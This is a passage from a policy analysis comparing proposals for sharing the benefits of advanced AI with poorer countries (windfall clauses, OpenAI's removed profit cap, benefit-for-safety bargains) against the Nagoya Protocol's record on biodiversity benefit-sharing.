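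Recipients can spend cash on anything, including things unrelated to AI, but dividing it is harder. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether each state should get an equal share or one proportional to its population, and who should distribute the money where public institutions are weak.

### Three motives that pull apart

Some supporters of these schemes want to speed up economic growth in poorer countries. Others care about technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Governments of countries with leading AI industries may also want allies, customers or support for their preferred rules.

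Suppose the United States gives an African government free time on American cloud servers. This is good for growth, since the country can start using AI without buying hardware. American strategists may like it too, because the United States can monitor the access and withdraw it at any time. A government that wants independence will see that control as the problem. Once its hospitals and tax offices rely on foreign AI, it will struggle to resist a threat to cut them off. It would be safer with chips in its own buildings, but the United States regards advanced chips as strategic goods and already restricts their export to some countries.

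Cash avoids most of this conflict and is probably the best choice if the only goal is to reduce poverty. But it does much less for a country that wants a say in how AI develops.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues first ask whether benefit-sharing might be redundant because markets will spread AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded freely available models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling fast. Regular use could still be expensive: a developer who sent a million tokens (fragments of words) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet each month and received a million back paid about $18, or 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. Falling prices will reduce that bill but won't get cables laid, so redundancy looks like a good objection to subsidising chatbots but not to building networks.

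Benefit-sharing may also be very hard to achieve, because the companies and governments that would have to pay for it gain little from it. Most rich countries already miss the United Nations target for foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers might spend $1 billion on computing power for a single training run by 2027. Those developers would not want to divert money from their next run.

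A third difficulty is risk. Wider access to powerful AI also means access for people who would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. More competition among companies building the most advanced models could also lead them to cut back on safety testing. These risks apply much more to sharing models and computing power than to sharing money.

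Rivalry between states is a fourth constraint. Governments will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security, so a programme that works well with today's systems could stop just as the benefits become large.

Powerful states could use benefit-sharing for coercion. A government could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction as a "benefit" in return for concessions. Or it could start a generous programme and make demands once the recipients depend on it.

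Coercion and redundancy are unlikely to both be serious problems for the same product. If several companies sell equally good AI cheaply everywhere, one government gains little leverage by threatening to withhold it. The danger of coercion is greatest for systems that only one or two countries can supply.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

In most of these schemes, recipients wait for somebody to make an offer. Some proposals would instead let countries bargain for AI benefits by accepting safety rules.

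*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that could make such an offer. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and use it to buy access to advanced AI or build its own. It would offer the systems to people whom the market serves badly, at fair prices and in languages they speak, and would also pay for training and infrastructure.

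Countries could earn membership in the Collaborative by joining a safety regime. A government might pass stricter AI laws or agree to limit its military AI, and in return its people would get access to the Collaborative's systems. Ho and colleagues also propose a separate governance organisation to set standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that could end up selling the Collaborative access to their systems.

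Ho and colleagues call the reward function "more speculative" and also have doubts about the Collaborative's development work. Poorer countries lack much more than access to AI, so other aid programmes might do more good for the same money. The Collaborative would also have to spread useful systems without spreading dangerous ones, which is difficult if the same general-purpose model can be used for both good and harm. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that have joined the safety regime.

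Sharing AI's benefits could also affect whether a country joins an AI race. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager compare a deal that offers technology in return for staying out of the race to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) summarises their argument that both sides can gain from sharing technology when one country is far ahead. The leader keeps its lead, and the laggards get technology they were unlikely to develop first. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect".

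An example with invented numbers shows how such a deal could go wrong. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country, and taking part costs 10. A laggard with a 5% chance of winning can expect to gain only 5, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 20%, the expected gain rises to 20 and the laggard joins the race. To prevent this, the leader would have to offer it benefits worth more than 10 on condition that it stays out. Dennis and colleagues warn of this effect, citing later work by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe. Sharing the wealth from AI instead would be safer in this respect, as long as the laggard did not spend the money on catching up.

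The United States could limit the danger by sharing benefits without giving away much power. It might offer other countries a model one or two generations behind its best, or one specialised for medicine. If the model ran on American servers, American officials could monitor its use, slow it down or switch it off. But a state expected to give up its own advanced AI programme may want more than a service that another government can cancel. It might demand a copy of the model, or a vote on how the United States develops and uses its most powerful systems.

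Such a state would also need to trust that the benefits will keep coming. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps, let international inspectors check compliance, or each deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they break the deal. These measures might be enough for ordinary aid or access to a commercial model. They would be much weaker if AI gave the leader such a large advantage that it could break its promises without consequences. A state that foresaw this might reject even a generous offer.

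The Future of Life Institute, in *Global Governance of AI*, expects many countries outside the AI frontier to join international rules only if they get a share of the benefits. This bargain looks more like the Convention on Biological Diversity than the windfall clause does, because the recipients give something in return. But species-rich countries already had the plants that companies wanted, whereas a country that could not build dangerous AI offers little by promising not to. The approach would therefore probably favour middle powers with data centres and engineers over the poorest states. It could even encourage a government to start a risky AI programme so that it had something to give up.

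### Would sharing entrench the leaders?

AI governance researchers Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij think benefit-sharing is most likely to strengthen the countries that already lead. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), they compare it to foreign aid as a tool of rivalry between the United States and China. AI may be worse than foreign aid in one respect, because fewer middle powers can offer an alternative supply. They also object to the vocabulary, because "sharing" can hide dependence and "benefits" can hide the extraction behind the profits.

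Their article offers little evidence that this outcome is the most likely, but governments' statements give it some support. Dennis and colleagues report that Trump administration officials have promoted access to American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles and promises AI infrastructure, products and services to poorer countries. Such programmes could still help the people who use them. For example, a new data centre may raise incomes even if the country that paid for it mainly wanted votes at the United Nations.

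Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to look for bargaining power of their own, and suggest India as a possible leader because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India could demand access to the best models, and help in building its own, as a condition of doing business there. It would then have the kind of leverage that biodiversity law gives to provider countries, but it would control access to customers instead of plants. A small country could hardly do this alone, so much depends on whether countries would negotiate together, which Wiaterek and Snoeij leave as a question for research.

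### Which precedents do the proposals use?

Most of the AI proposals draw on nuclear policy and global health. Common models include Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that cannot get it elsewhere.

| Work | Main precedents for sharing | Use of biodiversity law |
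|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Gavi, the Global Fund, the IAEA fuel bank and a postwar plan for an Atomic Development Authority | None for sharing; the biodiversity science panel IPBES serves as a model for an expert commission |
| Maas and Villalobos | Gavi, the Global Fund and the IAEA fuel bank | The Nagoya Protocol's ABS Clearing-House, in a list of neglected examples |
| Dennis and colleagues | CERN, Atoms for Peace, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Gavi, the Global Fund and climate technology transfer | None |
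| Wiaterek and Snoeij | Foreign aid, outer space and genetic resources in global health | A short criticism of the results, without naming the Convention or the Protocol |

Supporters of an American-led bargain can also cite the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe and gained allies and markets. Atoms for Peace, an American programme begun in the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology, is a less encouraging precedent because it may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

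The review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI is the broadest of the four works in the table, covering seven types of institution and 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Under the distribution of benefits, it lists three examples that could be promising but that nobody had yet used in the AI debate: the ABS Clearing-House, a UN climate technology centre and the UN's industrial development organisation.

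The Clearing-House is an odd choice for this category because it publishes permits and does not distribute anything. An AI version could still be useful as a register of who received access to which system and on what terms. But the Clearing-House does not show whether companies paid what they owed, so an exact copy would omit the information recipients care about most. Maas and Villalobos mention the Clearing-House only in passing and do not discuss how well the Protocol has worked.

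Wiaterek and Snoeij come closest to drawing a lesson from that record. They write that countries which give researchers access to genetic resources usually fail to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products, but they support this with a single sentence and no figures. A reader of all four works would learn that a biodiversity system exists and that something like it has disappointed people, but not what went wrong.

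### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had the closest thing to a windfall clause at a major AI company. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Investors could earn returns only up to a high limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (eWeek, *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*). Delaware's attorney general had issued a "statement of no objection" (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The foundation's stake of about 26% was worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, an announcement by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025).

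The two arrangements pay out in very different circumstances. Under a cap, the nonprofit receives nothing from investors' profits until they reach the limit, and then receives everything above it. A shareholder gets the same percentage at every level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old limits would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total:

| Total gains to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
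|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and better with the cap if its profits reach the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost an enormous amount in the exchange. He quotes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had said that success would mean "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", a view that would make the bottom rows of the table the most important.

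The foundation can also receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That restores some of what the foundation would gain from extreme success, but OpenAI did not publish the formula, so outsiders could not calculate how much.

Investors had a strong interest in removing the cap. eWeek reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut a planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that investors would prefer companies without such a promise, and SoftBank's terms fit that concern. OpenAI also removed the cap long before it earned a windfall, although an early promise was supposed to be easy to make and keep.

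As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues had found only one company in the AI supply chain, OpenAI, whose corporate structure forced it to distribute profits above a set level. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, but that status does not oblige it to give away any of its profits. Companies still make ordinary charitable donations, in amounts their managers choose.

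The Future of Life Institute has supported a project called the Windfall Trust, which could receive windfall money. It shares its name with one of the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. But a trust can collect only from companies that have promised to pay, so it does not solve the problem that the end of OpenAI's cap exposed.

### How much money has moved?

The OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, along with rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of those holdings. The grants went to more than 200 organisations, which received about $200,000 each on average.

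Grants have grown quickly since then. The foundation approved $1 billion in the eight months before December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. The $1 billion is 4% of the $25 billion that Taylor promised, without a timetable, at the restructuring. Taylor said the $25 billion would go to health and to technical protection against AI's risks. Work on either could help people everywhere, but Taylor did not reserve any of the money for poorer countries or give them a say in how the foundation spends it.

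Government programmes aim more directly at other countries, but the sums that Dennis and colleagues list are small. The figures also describe different stages of giving:

| Programme | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Promise without a timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation, eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Approved grants, of which it has paid several hundred million |
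| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $41 million | Grants made |
| American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge for training and access in developing countries |
| AI programme for Africa by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million, about $100 million | Funding commitment |
| Export-Import Bank of the United States, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Authorised finance for foreign buyers of American AI |

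The Export-Import Bank's money differs from the rest because it helps foreign customers buy American products. A purchase may benefit a hospital abroad, but it also benefits the American seller. Dennis and colleagues think governments are more likely to expand this kind of support because it serves their own economic interests. Such support could also tie buyers to one country's technology. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a much larger $1 billion plan for Kenya that includes a centre for local AI developers, though this is also a company investment rather than a share of profits.

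Some governments have also built public computing centres, but the American, British and European programmes mainly serve domestic researchers. Dennis and colleagues worry that these programmes could widen the gap with poorer countries.

The United Nations has made more progress on talks than on funding. Its AI Advisory Body argued for benefit-sharing in 2024, and that year member states agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the dialogue could work out a sharing scheme, though they fear that UN procedures are too slow for AI. A wider forum would at least include the 118 states that had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven.

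Dennis and colleagues also propose a global fund that would collect money from AI companies and leading AI states and make grants for development. In January 2025 the fund was still only an idea, with no agreed contributions. They judged that no programme then under way was large or inclusive enough to count as a global benefit-sharing scheme.

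## What has the Nagoya Protocol delivered?

The AI proposals are too new to have results, but the Nagoya Protocol's members have reported on their experience since 2014. By early 2026 they had received about 53 million dollars in exchange for access to genetic resources and related traditional knowledge. Twice as many countries reported non-monetary benefits, mostly research results, joint projects and training, as reported receiving money.

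These figures come from the CBD Secretariat's analysis of May 2026. By 9 March, 96 of the 142 parties had submitted their first national report. For the others, the Secretariat drew on the ABS Clearing-House and on documents filed under the Convention. Governments assessed themselves in the national reports. Most questions offered the answers "yes", "yes, to some extent" and "no", which governments seem to have interpreted differently.

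The sums of money are even harder to compare. Some governments reported one amount under the Protocol and another under the Convention, and the reports used different currencies and covered different years. The Secretariat calculated a lowest and a highest total from the possible readings and averaged the two, so the 53 million is a rough estimate.

### More laws and offices than in 2018

| What parties had done | February 2018 (105 parties) | March 2026 (142 parties) |
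|---|---|---|
| Adopted any ABS law, policy or administrative measure | 75 (71%) | 110 (78%) |
| Named an authority that can grant access | 57 (54%) | 105 (74%) |
| Set up at least one checkpoint | 29 (27%) | 65 (46%) |
| Issued permits | 19 (18%) | 64 (45%) |
| Published international certificates | 12 (11%) | 34 (24%) |
| Passed checkpoint information on through the Clearing-House | 9 (9%) | 15 (10%) |

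The percentages understate the growth because 37 countries joined in the meantime. The number of parties with a checkpoint more than doubled. But 44 of the 110 parties that have some kind of measure said they needed more rules to apply the Protocol fully.

Checkpoints are also much more common in the UN group of Western European and similar states, where 94% of parties have one, than in Africa (35%) or the Asia-Pacific region (about a quarter). Every party is required to have a checkpoint, and an Ethiopian plant can go to a company in Asia just as easily as to one in Europe. The gap matters less if most foreign samples end up in European laboratories.

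The IIFB (2026), a forum of indigenous peoples in the biodiversity negotiations, has reproduced the official review's draft findings with its own comments. The drafters concede that the figures do not show whether the new institutions work.

### Who received money

Only 28 parties reported receiving any money, which is 38% of the 74 that require consent. Twenty-three gave amounts.

| Recipient | Reported benefits | Share of $53 million |
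|---|---|---|
| India | $34.6 million | 65% |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 10% |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 9% |
| The other 20 parties together | about $8.5 million | 16% |

The Secretariat puts the top three countries' share at 82%, although the amounts it lists for them add up to 84%. Ten of the other parties received less than $100,000 each.

Twenty-two parties reported receiving access fees or upfront payments, the most common kind of payment. Seventeen received research funding, grants or scholarships, and 12 received milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. Some of the countries that received nothing had issued no permits, or only permits for non-commercial research. Others had granted commercial access but were still waiting for a product.

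The total leaves some money out. South Africa did not count what companies paid directly to the people who harvest the plants, and South Korea keeps its figures confidential to protect trade secrets. But not all the money that countries did report can be credited to the Protocol. India's National Biodiversity Authority has been collecting payments since 2008, six years before the Protocol took effect, and has received about 2.78 billion rupees in all, according to The Indian Awaaz's *NBA receives ₹9.68 crore under benefit-sharing framework in six months* (2026). India would probably have collected much of this money without the treaty.

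Seed companies paid about three-quarters of the 96.8 million rupees that the Indian authority received between April and September 2026, and food and drink companies paid the next largest share. In 1992, negotiators had blockbuster drugs in mind as the source of such payments.

One of those seed companies, Advanta, paid 29.4 million rupees for using genetic resources in 24 hybrid varieties of cauliflower, hot pepper, okra and tomato. It had obtained the material by buying another company, and officials could not trace it to any farmer, community or place. IANS's *Biodiversity Authority gives Rs 2.82 crore to States under benefit-sharing mechanism* (2026) reports that the authority divided nearly all the money among 27 state biodiversity boards and three councils in federal territories.

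India says that benefit-sharing payments have reached 10,414 local biodiversity committees and more than 210 individuals. Even if the committees had received the whole 34.6 million dollars, each would have received an average of about 3,300 dollars over roughly eight years.

Traditional knowledge has earned much less. Only ten parties reported receiving any money for it. Bhutan received $35,539, partly from a massage balm, a soap and a foot soak that companies or villagers make with local plants. It paid $29,096 of this directly to community groups and put the rest into a national fund.

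At the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026, governments and other funders announced almost $2 billion in new money for biodiversity, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The total consists of promises and includes private investment, but it is more than 35 times what the Protocol's members reported receiving since 2014.

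### Training, shared research and a village water supply

Fifty-nine parties, or 80% of those that require consent, reported non-monetary benefits from genetic resources. Fifty-six of them received information or research results. Fifty-one took part in scientific collaboration or joint publications, and 47 received training or similar support. Only 32 reported access to technology.

In one of the more detailed accounts, Malawi reported that its researchers learned genomic analysis in laboratories at home and abroad, and that young scientists trained on joint field projects. Foreign partners also funded several doctoral students and paid for master's students' tuition, research costs and laptops. For a country with few geneticists, this training may be worth more than a small access fee, because the students can later do research that Malawi would otherwise leave to foreigners. They can also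 help officials judge what an applicant is really asking for.

In Ethiopia, an agreement on East African sandalwood, a tree of the genus *Osyris*, benefited a whole village. The project created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity infrastructure that gives Lemat a pumped water supply around the clock. Ethiopia also reported that once the tree had a recognised economic value, people set up nurseries to reintroduce it to the rangelands. The Convention's negotiators had this kind of incentive to conserve in mind.

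Both accounts come from the governments concerned, and neither includes a comparison with what would have happened without the Protocol. Foreign universities funded African doctoral students before 2014, and a company that needs sandalwood may hire local people even if no treaty requires it. The number of countries receiving a benefit is also a poor measure of its value. A government can report "sharing of research results" if a visiting botanist emails a copy of an article. Costa Rica received 99 final project reports and 33 scientific publications between 2020 and its national report, but it is unclear whether anyone there used them.

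Many governments told the Secretariat that people undervalue non-monetary benefits. They may be right, though nobody has measured the benefits well enough to know. The draft findings reproduced by IIFB call for governments to document the quality, value and delivery of these benefits.

Seventy-three parties said the Protocol had contributed to conservation in their country, but 39 answered only "to some extent". Many were still drafting or setting up their systems, and pointed to greater awareness of what their genetic resources are worth. This awareness could help conservation later, but it is much weaker evidence of a contribution than direct results such as replanted trees.

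### Did compliance cost more than the benefits?

In July 2026 Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, published their own count of the money countries reported receiving. They used 103 national reports, a few more than the Secretariat had, and reached a similar total of 54 million dollars. Of the 65 countries with ABS legislation in their sample, 22 reported receiving money, over an average of about eight and a half years. Together these 22 countries received about 6.2 million dollars a year, or roughly 280,000 each. Across all 65 countries, the average is about 96,000 dollars a year.

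Van Vooren and Gevrenova compare these payments with what companies spend on compliance. They estimate that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and that a few spend more than 10 million. A company at the top of that range would spend more than all 22 countries receive combined. Compliance requires staff to work out which laws apply, systems to track each sample, and procedures that satisfy both the provider's country and the company's own.

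Covington advises companies on these rules, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the new UN fund for sequence data. The estimate comes from the firm's own practice, and the article does not say how many companies it covers or how they calculated their costs. Companies that hire specialist lawyers may also have unusually complicated business. Still, the comparison does not depend on the highest figures. If a large company typically spends 300,000 dollars a year, about 20 such companies would together spend as much as the countries receive. Surely more than 20 large drug, seed, food and cosmetics companies work with genetic resources, so compliance probably costs more than the countries receive in monetary benefits.

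Van Vooren and Gevrenova also take this spending as evidence that companies are not trying to avoid their obligations. This inference is less convincing, because a company that ignores the rules has no reason to ask a law firm how to follow them.

Governments have costs too. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least 315,000 dollars on administration and related operations between 2020 and May 2025. The two lawyers put this at 16% of the 2 million dollars that Brazil reported receiving, but that income covers about 25 years. The fund spent about 58,000 dollars a year, while Brazil's income averaged 80,000 dollars a year. The ratio for 2020 to 2025 depends on how much of the income came in those years, which the article does not report. The spending figures also exclude the cost of writing the law, reviewing applications and enforcing the rules.

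### Bargaining over samples that are probably worthless

Most samples never lead to a product, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a drug that would pay its home country 2 million dollars in royalties. The expected royalty is 200 dollars. If the lawyers and officials on both sides cost 20,000 dollars, a contract for that plant alone makes no sense. The two sides would need to cover at least 100 such plants in one agreement before the expected royalties even matched the cost of negotiating. (These numbers are invented, but the problem is the same for any rare and uncertain payoff.)

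Uncertainty also makes it hard to agree on a price, even when both sides are reasonable. The country asks for a high royalty because it fears giving away the one valuable plant, while the company offers a low one because it expects to find nothing. Peru's 15% rate for traditional knowledge, which users found too high, may be an example.

Provider governments often have few people who can judge an offer. The CBD Secretariat reports that this can require specialists in biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation, who may be scarce in the agencies that handle applications. Governments also told the Secretariat that they struggled to define a fair share.

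One way around the bargaining problem was to cover many samples in a single contract, and a famous early deal tried this. In 1991 the American drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit organisation, a little over 1 million dollars in money and equipment. INBio would supply extracts from plants, insects and microbes, and would receive a royalty on any drug Merck developed from them. It promised part of the money to Costa Rica's conservation areas. Merck did not have to bargain over each sample, and INBio received a useful sum even if every sample failed.

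Supporters presented Merck's deal with INBio as a model for the Convention, which governments adopted the following year. The deal paid for equipment and training, and the partners renewed it during the 1990s. But Merck never brought a drug from INBio's samples to market, so INBio never received the royalties that had attracted so much attention.

### Products that fail before they pay

Costa Rica told the CBD Secretariat that its early commercial agreements concentrated on drug companies and had not brought significant benefits because of the way that industry works. A drug can take more than ten years to develop, and most candidates fail. In the last decade Costa Rica has also worked with makers of cosmetics, plant-based medicines and food supplements, which bring products to market faster. It now reports the second-highest income of any party.

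Food supplements can fail as well. The San peoples of southern Africa have long eaten hoodia, a succulent plant, to suppress hunger and thirst. In the 1990s South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state body, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without asking the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in the drug company Pfizer. After press reports and a campaign on behalf of the San, the council signed an agreement in 2003 that promised them 8% of the milestone payments it received and 6% of its royalties.

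The San's 6% applies to the council's royalties, so their share of product sales is much smaller. If a company sold $100 million of hoodia products a year and paid the council a 2% royalty (an invented rate), the council would receive $2 million and the San would get $120,000 of that, or 0.12% of sales.

Pfizer had dropped the hoodia project by the end of 2003. Unilever, the consumer goods company, took it on but gave up in 2008 because of doubts about hoodia's safety and effectiveness. The San received some early milestone payments, but there was never a successful product to earn them royalties. A better contract could have given them more money upfront, but it could not have made the product succeed.

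### A hundred sets of rules

Van Vooren and Gevrenova count more than a hundred national ABS laws. The laws differ in what they cover, who can give consent and what a company owes. Malaysia has a national law, but its states of Sabah and Sarawak also have their own. Costa Rica does not require consent for material of uncertain origin from collections that predate April 2007. Fourteen of the 22 countries that reported receiving money also apply their laws to sequence data, while others cover only physical samples.

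A company that compares microbes from ten countries may need ten legal opinions before it knows whether the project is worth starting. It also has to keep the samples separate, because one contract may allow a use that another forbids. The company bears these costs even if it finds nothing and owes nobody any money.

National borders also complicated benefit-sharing for hoodia, because both the plant and the San are found in several countries. The San who signed the agreement with the South African council had to work out how to share any income with San in Namibia and Botswana. The Protocol calls for governments to cooperate in such cases, but the draft findings of the 2026 review describe this cooperation as limited.

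National differences are useful because governments can adapt the rules to their own land rights, communities and industries. The draft findings recommend clearer instructions and model contracts. These would make each country's rules easier to learn without making them all the same, but companies would still have to negotiate.

### Weak checks after the material leaves

A provider country depends on other countries to notice if a company breaks the rules abroad. Of the 78 parties that said they had measures to make users respect other countries' laws, only 19 had found and dealt with a violation. The British government had sent 12 advisory letters. These low numbers could mean that most users obey the law or that few officials are checking. Checkpoints in only 33 countries had received any information from users, so the second explanation seems at least as likely for much of the world.

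Governments have known about this weakness since at least 2018, when a decision under the CBD made compliance, monitoring and checkpoints priorities for further work. In *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, the German nature agency BfN attributes the CBD's poor results before the Protocol partly to missing compliance measures in user countries and partly to restrictive rules in provider countries.

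Those two causes reinforce each other. According to the draft findings in IIFB's statement, countries that fear losing control of their resources abroad tend to adopt more cautious access rules and their own monitoring systems. These measures give them some protection but also raise costs for users who intended to follow the rules.

Checking for a permit would not have prevented one of the best-known failures, a 2005 contract over teff, a gluten-free cereal that Ethiopian farmers have grown for thousands of years. Ethiopia signed the contract with a Dutch company, Health and Performance Food International, which wanted to sell teff products in Europe. Observers praised the deal as one of the most advanced of its time. In a 2012 study for Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, Regine Andersen and Tone Winge found that Ethiopia had received about 4,000 euros and a small research project that ended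 early.

The company went bankrupt in 2009. Its directors had other companies that could carry on the teff business and were not bound by the contract. They also held a broad patent on processing teff, which kept Ethiopia out of the same business in the European countries where the patent was valid. Ethiopia did not sue abroad, which would have been expensive. A Dutch court struck down the Dutch patent in 2018, in a dispute between two companies.

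The teff contract predated the Protocol, but a modern checkpoint might not have helped much, because the company had Ethiopia's permission and a signed agreement, which is what officials look for. Ethiopia needed a contract that bound the directors' other companies, and the money to enforce it in a Dutch court.

### Companies can choose an easier supplier

A provider has little bargaining power if a company can get similar material elsewhere. The company can turn to one of the 21 parties that do not require consent, or to older specimens in botanical gardens and other collections.

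Michael Halewood, who works on crop diversity at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, gives two main reasons why benefit-sharing has largely failed. In the Alliance's article *Researchers caution that biodiversity benefit-sharing needs a radically new approach* (2023), he says the existing systems are "pretty easy to avoid" by getting material from unregulated sources. He also says they are heavily bureaucratic because they try to regulate each use of each sample separately.

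A supplier country can easily lose bargaining power, as Ethiopia has with teff. Farmers in Idaho have grown the crop commercially since the 1980s, so a food company can buy American grain if Ethiopia asks for a high royalty. Ethiopia still has a far greater range of teff varieties, but that matters much less to someone who just wants gluten-free flour than to plant breeders.

The number of companies that have switched suppliers is hard to know because companies that never apply for a permit do not appear in the figures. Some users do come forward, and Benin reported that it had legalised earlier access at their request. Côte d'Ivoire received similar requests, mainly from collections outside the plants' natural surroundings, but could not process them because it had no law in place.

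The low success rate of products probably limits income more than any of the other causes. Better checkpoints would help a country collect its share from a successful drug, but would not make success more likely. The experience of India and Costa Rica suggests that governments can do better by dealing with industries that turn genetic resources into products more quickly. The cost of negotiation limits how many of the smaller deals are worth making.

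### Did the rules slow down research?

Botanists and zoologists also need permits for non-commercial research in many countries. Most of the permits that governments reported were for non-commercial purposes, so much of the paperwork falls on people whose projects are unlikely to make money for anyone.

In 2018 the entomologist K. D. Prathapan and four colleagues argued in *Science* that national laws passed under the Convention had made it harder for biologists to collect specimens and share them across borders, and that this hurts the study of the species the Convention is supposed to protect. Their article, *When the Cure Kills*, had 172 co-signatories from 35 countries. The signatures show that the complaint was widespread, but they come from people who chose to sign, and they do not measure how many projects the laws delayed or stopped.

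Christine Frison and Elsa Tsioumani are more cautious, writing that unclear rules have "arguably" caused difficulties for academic research (in a chapter of *Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources, Information and Traditional Knowledge*, edited by Lawson, Rourke and Humphries, 2023). They also blame patents, since a public laboratory may have to search for and negotiate over patents on its materials and methods. Benefit-sharing laws can add to this work.

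Under the Protocol, governments have a duty to encourage research that helps conservation, including through simpler procedures for non-commercial work. The number of parties that say they do this rose from 48 in 2018 to 81 in 2026, but the Secretariat's indicator counts policies, not waiting times or abandoned projects. According to the draft findings, governments understand the duty in different ways, and simpler procedures need to be used more widely.

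A convincing study would compare research before and after a country adopted its law with research over the same periods in similar countries that did not adopt one. It could count field trips, loans of specimens and joint publications. Costa Rica's 99 project reports alone cannot show how its law affected research, because we would also need to know how many projects researchers would have finished under simpler rules. A rise in work led by local scientists might also partly offset a fall in foreign expeditions, and some provider governments would consider that a success.

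Governments have good reason not to exempt academics entirely, since a company can use a published discovery without signing a contract. Research that starts as non-commercial and later becomes commercial is difficult to handle. A government could give academics quick permission on the condition that they ask again before any commercial use, but it would need a way to find out if they did not. Several countries already require non-commercial researchers to share their results, which at least lets officials see what they found.

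### The case for the Protocol

Benefit-sharing has raised disappointingly little money. Frison and Tsioumani accept that it has not produced the income for conservation that its supporters expected. At 6.2 million dollars a year, it would cover about 0.003% of the annual shortfall in biodiversity funding, which governments estimated in 2022 at 200 billion dollars. But Frison and Tsioumani point out that the treaties also created binding obligations and an ethos of sharing in international environmental law. Van Vooren and Gevrenova criticize the costs but agree that the Protocol was never only about finance.

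The hoodia case illustrates what a right to consent can change. A state research body patented San knowledge without speaking to the San, and no clear rule stopped it. The Protocol's rules on community consent now also cover traditional knowledge. By 2026, 73 parties said they had measures to share the benefits of such knowledge with the communities that hold it, up from 41 in 2018. The San also negotiated again over rooibos tea, and in 2019 South Africa's rooibos industry agreed to pay San and Khoi communities 1.5% of the price that farmers receive for the crop.

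Progress on these rights is still uneven. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB), whose members the rules are supposed to help, expressed concern about how slowly governments are applying them. A legal right to be consulted does little for a community that hears about the application too late or has nobody to read the contract.

Supporters also ask for patience. Thirty-five more parties have ABS measures now than in 2018, and a product based on a permit issued last year may not earn anything until the 2030s. India and Costa Rica had rules long before the Protocol and now earn the most, which is consistent with income growing with experience. Brazil fits this pattern less well, with an average of only 80,000 dollars a year over about 25 years. Costa Rica's drug contracts from the 1990s have not produced significant income in three decades. Patience seems more reasonable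 for new laws aimed at seeds or cosmetics than for those that rely on a blockbuster drug.

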